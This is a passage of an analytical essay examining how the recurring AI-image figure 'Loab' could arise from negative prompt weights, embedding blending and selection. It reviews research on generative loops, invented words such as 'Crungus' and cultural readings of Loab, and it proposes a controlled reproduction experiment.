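The other system is Image Variations, Justin Pinkney's version of Stable Diffusion. According to Lambda's *Stable Diffusion Image Variations Model Card*, Pinkney replaced the text encoder with CLIP's image encoder and trained the model further. The encoder takes images at only 224 by 224 pixels. Pinkney released the first version days before Swanson's thread, so it can't have made the April pictures. Swanson did report, however, that it recognised Loab "extremely consistently".

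Image generators can combine two pictures in more than one way. DALL-E 2 can rotate from one picture's embedding towards the other's, and the halfway point gives both equal weight. A later model by Pinkney, described in Lambda Labs' *Image Mixer*, receives several embeddings side by side without averaging them, so how much each one influences the result depends on what the network learned. Swanson's generator may have used either method or another one.

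### Halving and choosing

Suppose a program averages two embeddings equally, and the user combines each result with a new, unrelated image. The original image contributes 1/2 of the first result, 1/4 of the second and 1/8 of the third. After ten combinations, its share is 1/1,024.

Similarity to the original falls much more slowly, because image embeddings share a large component. The table assumes that any two unrelated pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.47, the average derived earlier for CLIP images, and that each rendered picture exactly matches its target embedding.

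| Crossings | Share of the original | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.59 |

Blending pictures cancels much of what distinguishes them and leaves what they share, so a blend with no trace of the original would still have a cosine similarity of 0.58 to it. A similarity of 0.6 between Loab and a distant descendant would therefore be almost no evidence that the descendant inherited anything from her.

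A picture's share of the original Loab image doesn't have to halve with each generation. If both parents carry a share of 1/4, so does their child. Swanson stressed that Loab persisted without the original image, but a descendant brings part of the original with it. She hasn't published a family tree of the pictures, so nobody can work out the shares.

The user's choice among the results matters even more. In an invented example, the original has a recognisability score of 1, and the average child scores half as much as its parent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within a batch. If the user picks a child at random each time, the average score after ten crossings is 0.001. If the user keeps the most recognisable of four, that picture is typically about one standard deviation above the batch average, so each crossing halves the score and then adds about 0.21. The score falls to 0.71, 0.56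 and 0.49 over the first three crossings and levels off at 0.41. With 16 pictures to choose from, it levels off at 0.71.

This works because the program encodes the chosen picture, so a chance resemblance becomes part of the next image prompt. But the user can only choose from the images the generator produces. Long dark hair and a sad expression will often appear by chance, but a particular arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth hardly ever will. Selection should therefore preserve a type of woman better than a specific individual.

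We don't know how Swanson chose her parent pictures. An artist exploring a figure has an obvious reason to continue with the pictures that show it, so she could have biased the selection without intending to.

### Disappearing and coming back

The same arithmetic shows how Loab can vanish for a few generations and return, as Swanson described. If people recognise her only when her share is at least 1/5, they won't see her in a descendant with 1/8. Crossing that descendant with a relative that has 1/2 produces a child with 5/16, which is enough for people to recognise her again.

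If the program encodes each finished picture, however, only what is in the picture can pass to the next generation. The hidden share would have to appear there in a form that viewers don't connect with her, such as a colour scheme or a mass of dark strands. Only a program that stores and blends the embeddings themselves could pass on something that isn't in the picture.

An embedding can contain information that an obvious test misses. Ramesh and colleagues used a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" attached to it. CLIP gave the label "Granny Smith" a probability of 0.02 per cent and "iPod" 99.98 per cent. Yet DALL-E 2's decoder usually drew apples from the same embedding and never drew an iPod.

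They also found that the embedding is poor at recording which attribute belongs to which object. When the decoder redrew coloured objects, it often swapped their colours. Similarly, the red of Loab's cheeks could move elsewhere in the scene during a crossing and return to a face in a later image. That is speculation, but someone could check it by repeatedly encoding and redrawing the published pictures.

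Loab could also reappear without inheriting anything from earlier images of her, if the model readily draws women like her. One of the default images that Simonen and colleagues found in Midjourney was a stereotyped woman with a bird in place of a hat, who appeared for quite different prompts. Adding style words changed her appearance but kept the motif. To rule this out for Loab, a researcher would need series of image crossings that never included her. If those produced Loab-like women just as often, inheritance would not be needed to explain her reappearances.

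### Loab and the celebrities

Swanson's strongest claim, which she made to PC Gamer, is that most celebrities become more distorted after an image prompt, whereas Loab "pretty much stays the same even after several generations". Read replied that if you keep asking for combinations with a creepy-looking woman, it shouldn't be entirely surprising that bits of her persist, especially her hair. He is surely right, and the dilution example shows how long those traits could last. But he doesn't explain why Loab would last longer than a celebrity given the same treatment.

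The encoder may explain this. *InstaFace* (2025) argues that CLIP can lose individual facial identity because it works at low resolution and was trained mainly to match images with text. *InstantID* (2024) calls the CLIP embedding "coarse-aligned" and uses an embedding from a face-recognition model instead. In a *ControlFace* (2024) experiment, a generator given only a CLIP image embedding scored 0.16 for identity similarity, compared with 0.82 when a network for facial detail was added.

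A picture of a celebrity fails as a likeness if the face is slightly wrong. Loab is easier to preserve because she is recognizable from a simple description, as an older woman with long hair, red triangles on her cheeks and a devastated look. CLIP learned from captions, so it should preserve those features much better than the exact proportions of a famous face. If so, Swanson may have observed a real difference between Loab and celebrities that has little to do with negative weights, and any invented woman who is as easy to describe would persist in the same way.

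People also judge a celebrity's likeness and Loab's by different standards. Many photographs show how a celebrity should look, but Loab exists only in generated pictures. Swanson still saw "Loabness" in pictures where the red cheeks had disappeared. *The Significance of Hair for Face Recognition* describes a well-known composite in which Bill Clinton's features, surrounded by Al Gore's hair, look like Gore at a casual glance. It also cites a review suggesting that hair and other external features matter relatively more for recognizing unfamiliar faces. Long dark hair might therefore be enough for someone who doesn't know Loab's face well to see her again.

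Unfamiliarity can also make one person look like several. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* describes an experiment in which British participants sorted photographs of Dutch celebrities they didn't know. They split photographs of the same person into several identities, while Dutch participants sorted the same photographs perfectly. People new to Loab might similarly miss a real continuity that Swanson could see after looking at hundreds of pictures.

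The result may also depend on the model and its version. Given "Girl with a Pearl Earring", the first version of Pinkney's model produced variations, while the second, trained for longer, reproduced the painting almost perfectly. Lambda attributes this to memorisation, so the second version would probably preserve an obscure face less well.

A controlled comparison could use the measurements in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026), a benchmark of how well generators keep a subject recognisable. The researchers work for Phota Labs, whose own product is among the systems tested, but their methods are still useful. They average the face-recognition embeddings of several photographs of a person, compare each output with that average, and report how many outputs pass at a range of thresholds. Because these scores don't always match perceived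 likeness, they also ask the subjects, or people who know them, to judge the outputs blind. They found that identity degraded more when edits followed one another.

For Loab, the starting faces should include her first pictures, a set of celebrities, and two sets of newly generated women, one with equally distinctive hair and skin and one without. Every face would be crossed in the same way with the same partner pictures. A program would pick the next parent at random in half of the lines, and a person would pick the most recognisable child in the other half. Raters would first study several pictures of each invented woman, so that they knew her about as well as they knew the celebrities. They would then judge the results both with the hair visible and with it cropped out.

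If Loab outlasted all the others under random picking, Swanson would be right that she is unusually firmly fixed in the model. If the distinctive invented women lasted just as long, describable features would be enough to explain her persistence. If Loab lasted longer only when people picked the parent images, that would point to selection. And if the software measured no difference but the raters still called the celebrities more distorted, the difference would be in how viewers perceive the images.

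### Loops in which nobody chooses

Some researchers have removed the user's choice by letting generators run on their own output. The largest of these studies is *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025). Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, the vision-language model LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The study combined 100 deliberately dissimilar starting prompts with seven settings for the randomness of the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. The guidance scale was 7.5, with no negative prompts.

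The starting subjects disappeared. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and passed through a library to a luxurious red room. The descriptions changed quickly at first, and after about 20 rounds the amount of change per round became steady. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups:

- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
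- cities at night
- gothic cathedrals
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- domestic scenes and food
- palaces
- villages and countryside
- landscapes and animals in dramatic light

They call the result "visual elevator music". It shows that a loop can make very different prompts converge without any negative weight, but it does not support the idea that generators drift towards horror. On the list, a stormy lighthouse comes closest to being menacing, and none of the groups consists of portraits, let alone portraits of one distressed woman.

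The count of 12 motifs is fairly uncertain. The grouping method divides any collection into groups, and it suggested between 14 and 20 groups for single randomness settings but only 12 for all 700 runs together. Hintze and colleagues interpret the lower number as overlap between the settings, but it may equally reflect the method's imprecision. Either way, 12 motifs are hard to reconcile with their statement that all the runs reached nearly identical pictures.

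The loop also differs from Swanson's crossings because every image has to pass through a 50-word description. LLaVA was instructed to use "vivid, artistic terms", which may favour scenery and dramatic light. When the researchers tried four image generators with four describing models, with 40 runs for each pair, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of image generator for 0.2 per cent. Swanson's image crossings had no text stage, so they might have produced different images even if the generator had the same tendencies.

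Hintze suspects that the motifs come from what people most often photograph, but the study didn't vary the training data. The end points also aren't permanent, since runs of up to 1,000 rounds sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif after several hundred, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*. A motif that vanishes and returns would therefore not be unique to Loab.

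Other text loops suggest that some subjects persist better than others. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), runs that started with toilets showed them in fewer than 40 per cent of pictures from the tenth generation onwards. Fire hydrants declined similarly, but people did not. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) uses such loops to find which pairs of concepts stay together, and the same method could test whether red cheeks and gore do. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) started some of its loops from photographs of emotional faces. From the second round, the CLIP similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75, so little changed in any one round, though small changes can still add up to a different person.

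*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) describes the closest laboratory equivalent of repeated image prompting, though it used no text. Vats, Crandall and Goree trained a diffusion model on five kinds of animal and then left it unchanged. In each round, an image-recognition network extracted features from 10,000 pictures, and the diffusion model generated one new picture from each set of features. Over 50 rounds, the animals became tangled, but rough signs of their kind survived.

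The theory predicts that a loop with fresh randomness in every round eventually loses all trace of its starting point, so the signs that survived suggest that this loss can be slow. The pictures were small, none of the categories was human, and nobody combined one picture with another. This limited comparison suggests that a general type, such as a long-haired woman with a ruined face, is more likely to survive than one woman's exact features.

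## How well does this account fit the Loab record, and does it leave room for meaning?

A push away from a prompt can favour an unexpected kind of picture, and image prompts can preserve an easily described woman when her picture is repeatedly crossed with others. Both fit what Swanson reported, but this is weak evidence for the account. If her logo prompt had produced a bowl of soup or an empty field, the same arithmetic would have explained that too, with different guesses about which pictures fit the prompt worst. A picture of Marlon Brando, which she was checking for, is about the only result that would have been hard to explain.

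### One artist and a chosen set

Swanson published her two negated prompts, an outline of how she combined the pictures, and some of the results. She didn't publish the model, its version, the seeds, the guidance strength or the number of other prompts she had tried. PC Gamer reports that she asked for the program's name to stay secret because so many of the Loab pictures contain excessive gore. That reason is believable, but the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking her account.

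In The Mary Sue's *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab*, Swanson says that she often edits her work, for example by removing extra limbs or correcting colours, but that the main Loab pictures are "not touched up". Even if that is true, the public has seen only the pictures she chose to post, out of at least a thousand that she says contain some trace of Loab. Another Twitter user, who claimed to have been around when Loab first appeared, vouched for her in the thread but gave no settings either.

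Selection may also have affected the discovery. Suppose one negated prompt in a hundred produces the same striking person four times. Someone who tries two prompts has a 2 per cent chance of finding such a person, and someone who tries a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. If 10,000 people try two prompts each, about 200 of those prompts will produce such a person, and the public will probably hear about the most frightening result. Swanson describes only two negated prompts, but she doesn't claim they were the only ones she tried.

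Even the type of program is uncertain. Swanson told The Mary Sue that she started making images with Deep Daze and then VQGAN+CLIP. These older tools don't use classifier-free guidance. They repeatedly adjust an image to improve CLIP's rating of how well it matches the text, so a minus sign would make them optimize for the worst match. If she used something similar in April 2022, the popular map with its farthest point would be more accurate than the guidance formula. This is unlikely because the first Loab pictures look photographic and those tools usually gave much less coherent results, but outsiders can't rule it out.

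### Attempts to make Loab again

The only public attempts to reproduce Loab are in a few forum posts. The user who started the thread *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1* tried Swanson's second prompt in an online demonstration of Stable Diffusion, with and without a space before the colons. Both times the program ignored the minus sign and drew the words. The user therefore found Swanson's story "highly suspect", but this program would have failed whether or not the story was true, so the failure isn't evidence either way.

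SVSUKE, in *"LOAB :: -1" in the flesh*, used the figure's name instead. Another user in that discussion had failed to get Loab from either Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and a third pointed out that her name wasn't in the original prompt. Negating "Loab" steers a program away from whatever that string evokes. Typing the name without a minus sign wouldn't help either if the model had learned from pictures collected before she existed.

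Even a careful failed attempt to reproduce the result on a different model would be weak evidence against the original. The image a negative weight leads to depends on the training data, the guidance formula, its strength and small differences between very low probabilities, so a real effect could produce a different figure in another model, or none. Results can also vary between models with ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) reports that the same invented words can work differently in different models, possibly because of differences in training data, size and design.

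The failures count a little against Swanson's wider claim to Vice that Loab exists in several models. If she were easy to find in all of them, somebody should have documented her in an open model by now, and nobody seems to have. But Swanson may have meant only that other models draw Loab well when given her picture. That would be a much weaker claim, and the describable features of her face could explain it.

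A successful reproduction of Loab would now also be hard to interpret, because a recent model may have been trained on pictures of her. Those pictures have been online since September 2022, and Swanson has speculated that future models will learn Loab from them.

One forum user states as fact that the program was Midjourney, and another repeats it as an allegation, but neither gives evidence. PC Gamer may have encouraged the guess by placing a remark about gore from Midjourney's founder after Swanson's request for secrecy, though the founder was talking about users in general. The prompt's double colon matches Midjourney's syntax, and its weight of −1 is consistent with the whole-number weights Midjourney lists for its first three versions. Midjourney now rejects prompts whose weights add up to a negative number, but it may not have done so in April 2022.

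The rule does prevent a straightforward test on Midjourney today. A user could get around it by adding a positive part with a weight of 2, such as "picture::2", to bring the total to 1, but Swanson's request had no positive prompt.

### A quirk, a staged story or a cultural object

Swanson presents Loab as a real quirk of image models. In her thread, she attributes Loab's link with gore to "some kind of emergent statistical accident". In *What I Learned from Loab*, the description of a December 2023 talk, she calls Loab an "emergent character" that arises in certain models and can be reached with negatively weighted prompts.

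Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told New Scientist in September 2022 that she thought such pictures reflected the limitations of image generators rather than a creepy emergent property. She was more worried about how easily urban legends grow out of things she considered boring, and how seriously people take them.

Aitken's view fits everything in the record, but "limitation" can mean two things. The network may have learned the data badly, or the sampling procedure may distort what even a perfect network would have learned. Guidance overshoots and loses variety even with exact scores, so better training alone wouldn't necessarily remove figures like Loab. If the constant push from guidance causes them, changing the guidance formula should help more.

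Known quirks of this kind also tend to be duller than Loab. Liu and Kühr (2023) repeatedly gave Stable Diffusion its own pictures as input. Depending on the settings, the pictures turned into purple patterns or a small set of "mundane concepts". Swanson also used images as input, but combined them with other images. Liu and Kühr's result supports the idea that models return to certain subjects, but gives no reason to expect those subjects to be horrifying.

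A second reading is that Swanson staged the whole thing. One forum user claimed that she had made the story up and cited an online encyclopaedia article, but the user who had tried the prompt checked the article and found no such claim. Vice compares Loab with creepypasta, horror stories that people copy around the internet as though they were true. It also mentions that some AI artists claimed to have found a "hidden language" in DALL-E, which others mostly failed to reproduce.

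Swanson knew how to tell a story. She opened the thread by calling it "a true horror story", and told The Mary Sue that she "knew the Loab story was good", although she hadn't expected its success. According to Waite's article in Dazed, she was soon selling Loab merchandise. She also said that her art explores how AI pictures can seem to have no author, and asked about an affecting picture, "did I mean to do it or was it the AI?"

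An artist with that interest has a reason to leave the origin of her pictures unclear. This is evidence that she presented them carefully, but not that she faked them. Someone who really got four pictures of the same sad woman could tell the story this way, so the first two readings are compatible unless "staged" means that the prompts never produced those pictures, which nobody has shown. Swanson has posted what she called proof that Loab dates from April, but a date wouldn't show how Swanson made the pictures.

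The third reading treats Loab as a cultural object, and Pfefferkorn and Sunde develop it furthest. They begin with imagined affordances, a term Peter Nagy and Gina Neff introduced in 2015 for abilities that people project onto a technology, whether or not it has them. In 2016, Neff and Nagy applied it to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became offensive after Twitter users encouraged it. Some people saw Tay as a reflection of human behaviour, while others saw a machine out of control. Pfefferkorn and Sunde argue that people's responses to Loab show similar beliefs about image generators, above all the belief that there is a spirit in the machine.

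They place this belief in a long history. Spiritualists began claiming to communicate with the dead by tapping in 1848, four years after the public debut of Morse code. In the 1860s, when photographs of the American Civil War dead were circulating, William Mumler offered bereaved people portraits that supposedly showed their lost relatives as spirits. His work led to a court case and attempts to expose his methods, but occult photography lasted well into the 1930s.

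Mumler's pictures were convincing partly because people trusted the camera as an objective instrument. The historian John Harvey describes photography's "paradoxical double identity" as both a tool of scientific inquiry and an almost magical way to summon the dead. Pfefferkorn and Sunde find the same combination in Loab. Her story seems to reveal something technical about negative weights, but it also features a specialist who knows how to reach a hidden place and bring something back.

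The rest of Pfefferkorn and Sunde's argument concerns gender. They describe the first published picture as highly androgynous, with stubble on the upper lip and jaw, yet Swanson called the figure a woman and so did journalists, who used words such as "nightmarish" and "demonic". Commentators then took the gory pictures of Loab with children to show a murderous mother. Pfefferkorn and Sunde point out that the pictures could equally show a mother grieving for a dead child. They connect the hostile reading with older stories about witches and female cyborgs, in which women and machines both threaten to escape control.

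Pfefferkorn and Sunde also discuss a journalist who asked the text model GPT-3 to answer questions as Loab. GPT-3 wasn't necessarily connected to the unnamed image generator, so its answers were another case of people giving the figure a voice. Pfefferkorn and Sunde want to use Loab to make the technical processes visible rather than dismiss her, and they locate the uncanniness "not only in the image, but our view of the technology".

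This is a good argument about the reception of Loab. The adjectives come from articles about her, and anyone can check the alternative reading of the mother against the pictures. It is harder to know whether the reaction depended on Loab's gender, since the paper compares her only briefly with a male figure, Crungus, who attracted less attention. Loab also came with a better story and much more gore, which may explain the difference.

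The comparison with Mumler has limits too. He sold his pictures as portraits of the dead, whereas Swanson has said that "Loab isn't really haunted, of course". Pfefferkorn and Sunde also go beyond how people received the image when they attribute the "grotesque" woman to a failure to become Marlon Brando. Brando appeared only in the first prompt, which produced a logo, and not in the second, which produced Loab.

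### Crungus, a figure without a minus sign

In June 2022, Guy Kelly typed the invented word "Crungus" into Craiyon and kept getting a monstrous, hairy humanoid. Craiyon was free, so anyone could try the same word, and many people did. This makes Crungus much better evidence of recurrence than the Loab record. It also shows that a figure can recur without a negative weight or, strictly speaking, a diffusion model, because the first version of Craiyon built its pictures by predicting a sequence of coded pieces.

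Typing "Krampus" into Craiyon gave different pictures from typing "Crungus", which counts against the obvious explanation that the creature was based on Krampus, a horned figure from Alpine folklore. Kelly wondered whether the program was responding to the end of "Crungus", which resembles the name of the heavy metal performer Oderus Urungus, or treating the word as some kind of orc. Users have since reported that a later version of Craiyon no longer produces the same creature.

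Experiments with other invented words make that sort of explanation plausible. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* describes a technique it calls evocative prompting, in which made-up words that look like Latin species names reliably produce organisms, and words that look like place names in a particular language produce typical features of the region where that language is spoken. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) tested invented words for sound symbolism, the tendency to associate certain sounds with sharp or rounded shapes, and found that the shapes in the generated pictures noticeably matched the type of word.

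In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) searched for more words that, like "Crungus", consistently produce a similar figure. He made 16 pictures for each of 354 words and strings with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used CLIP to find each picture's closest match among all 5,664. A word's score was the share of its pictures whose closest match came from the same word. Random matching would give a score of about 0.003.

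| Kind of prompt | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Known words, including "crungus" | 4 | 0.67 |
| Invented from suggestive sounds, such as "cr-" and "-oid" | 200 | 0.37 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.21 |
| Unpronounceable consonants | 50 | 0.14 |

Some meaningless strings therefore produce consistent pictures, although at least half of the consonant strings scored zero. Fraser highlights three invented words with perfect scores: "snudgeoid" produced robots, "crashax" produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix" produced characters in the style of French and Belgian comics. He attributes these results to the words' sounds, but he rejected "crashor" for containing "crash" and kept "crashax", which also contains it. Resemblance to real words could explain much of the result.

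Fraser also states that Crungus was in no training dataset, but he doesn't show how he checked. His score compares whole pictures, so a word that always produces off-road vehicles can score perfectly even if no two pictures show the same vehicle. Crungus is therefore better understood as a type of creature that a word evokes. Swanson made a narrower claim about Loab, that the same woman appeared in all four pictures.

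The comparison weakens any argument that starts from repetition alone. When a figure keeps returning, the first thing to check is whether the words in the prompt evoke it. That seems unlikely for Loab, since the minus sign should have pushed the image away from whatever "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" evokes.

### What a causal explanation leaves open

At each step, a sampler works from the prompt, the unfinished picture, the settings, the model's trained weights and sometimes a little fresh noise. A message would need a sender able to influence one of these, and nothing in the record requires such a sender. This is a reason not to believe in a hidden agent, but it doesn't prove that our explanation of Loab is correct.

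This account leaves room for cultural content in the pictures. The training data shape the sign-flipped target through p(x), how common a picture is, and p(c | x), how well the words fit it. Both depend on what people photographed, published and wrote in captions. The possible link between reddened faces and horror would be one example.

Researchers can measure such associations. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports that more than 90 per cent of the pictures Stable Diffusion made for prompts about AI contained humanoids. Most AI systems have no body, so the model presumably learned to draw AI this way from stock images and illustrations. A complete causal explanation of those pictures would have to include the cultural habit of drawing AI as a robot.

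Claims about meaning therefore conflict with the mechanism only when they offer a rival cause for the picture:

| Claim about Loab | Does it conflict with the mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Something inside the model is trying to communicate | Yes. It adds a sender that the calculation doesn't need. |
| She is what the model hides behind Marlon Brando | Yes. The prompt that produced her contained nothing about him. |
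| She comes back because she wants to | Yes, if meant literally. Image prompts and selection can preserve her features. |
| The data associate faces like hers with horror | No. The association would work through the mechanism. |
| Journalists saw a witch or a bad mother because of older stories | No. This is about viewers, and their articles are the evidence. |
| The pictures convey grief | No. This is about what the pictures show. |

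Stephen Marche's description of Loab in The Atlantic as an emanation of "the unconscious visual mind" is harder to assess because it can be read in two ways. If he meant that she is a product of millions of people's pictures, his description is consistent with the mechanism. If he meant that a negative weight reveals what those people have repressed, he was making a causal claim that the formula doesn't support. A negative weight favours pictures that fit the words badly, whether or not anyone has repressed them.

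An interpretation in the lower half of the table can still be poor. However the program made the pictures, they may show a bereaved mother, so calling Loab a child killer goes beyond them. Carly Cassella's comparison in ScienceAlert of Loab to a tronie, a Dutch painting of a face that doesn't portray a particular person, seems better to me. It suits a figure with no original, and a viewer can find such a face moving without believing that anybody is behind it.

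Swanson also shaped this process intentionally, choosing what to negate, which pictures to combine and which results to publish. If the sequence of pictures tells a story about grief, Swanson can be its author even though no one designed the first face.

### An experiment that could settle the general question

No published study seems to have tested whether a lone negative weight produces recurring people. Fraser came closest, with three small tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. He used the same ten seeds each time and used recognition software to measure how similar the faces were. The unwanted features were Marilyn Monroe's, such as blonde hair and a beauty mark, and the opposite features included black hair and a severe expression.

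| Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Pictures with a detectable face | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite features | Standard terms for poor quality | 9 of 10 | 0.245 |
| Plain studio portrait of a woman | Monroe's features | 7 of 10 | 0.071 |
| Opposite features | Monroe's features | 7 of 10 | 0.287 |

When only the negative prompt described particular features, the faces differed from one another, and no two had a similarity above 0.149. Faces were more alike when the positive prompt asked for a specific look, as one would expect if negation had no special effect. This is mild evidence against the idea that avoiding a description leads to the same person each time, but it rests on seven faces, and the positive prompt always asked for a woman.

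The third test produced distorted faces that Fraser calls "eldritch". He attributes them to the two prompts acting together. But the positive prompt included "sunken eyes" and "skeletal features", and the listed negative prompt lacked the quality terms used in the first test, which normally discourage malformed pictures. Either difference could have contributed to the distortion. He also judged the distortion by eye, apparently knowing which test each picture came from.

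A better experiment would use an open model trained on data collected before Swanson's thread, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that it couldn't have learned Loab from the publicity. The researcher would publish a list of 300 prompts in advance, containing Swanson's two and similar numbers of prompts for logos, people and unrelated things. The researcher would then run each prompt with a negative weight and no positive prompt, using the same 64 seeds at η = 0.5, 1, 3 and 6.5. Dynamic Negative Guidance, whose push away from the prompt fades, would be the control.

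That makes 96,000 pictures. At η = 0 the negated words have no effect, so all 300 prompts would give the same 64 pictures. Using 19,200 different seeds for the empty prompt would match the number of pictures at each of the other settings.

Dynamic Negative Guidance should barely change the empty-prompt pictures when the negative prompt is "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo", since almost none of those pictures fit the description. This is a useful check that the control works. Concept Removal Guidance would be a less suitable control because its presence score depends on how the positive prompt changes the unconditional prediction, and here there is no positive prompt.

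Face-recognition software would then group the faces without access to the prompts or settings, and people would check the groups with the labels hidden. The researcher should set the threshold for "the same person" using ordinary portraits from the same model, because generated faces may resemble one another more than real ones do. Suppose one in 10,000 unrelated pairs would pass this threshold by chance. 64 faces form 2,016 pairs, so 300 prompts would give about 60 false matches at each setting. A single matching pair would therefore be weak evidence, but a group of ten or more from one prompt would be hard to attribute to chance.

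Different prompts run with the same seed also begin from the same noise, which could make their pictures alike, so comparisons between prompts should use only pictures with different seeds. Results for prompts that produce few faces should be reported separately, because otherwise an increase in portraits could be mistaken for the same person recurring.

The account doesn't require every picture to show the same figure. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) tested ordinary positive guidance on FLUX, a newer open model. As the guidance scale rose, a larger share of pictures resembled the one the theory predicts for starting noise made entirely of zeros, but some variety remained even at high scales. The experiment should therefore measure how the size of the largest group of matching faces changes with η, rather than require 64 identical women.

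If each prompt brought back its own person, negative weights would be creating many separate figures, whereas the same person returning for unrelated prompts would mean the model had a shared end point. The share of successful prompts would also show how lucky Swanson must have been. Her experience would be ordinary if one in three prompts succeeded, but at one in 300 she would have needed either luck or many attempts she didn't mention.

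If no recurring people appeared, the account would fail for that model, though an unnamed model might behave differently. Only Swanson can provide the details needed to settle the case of Loab herself, which are the program's name, version and settings and the seeds of the first four pictures.
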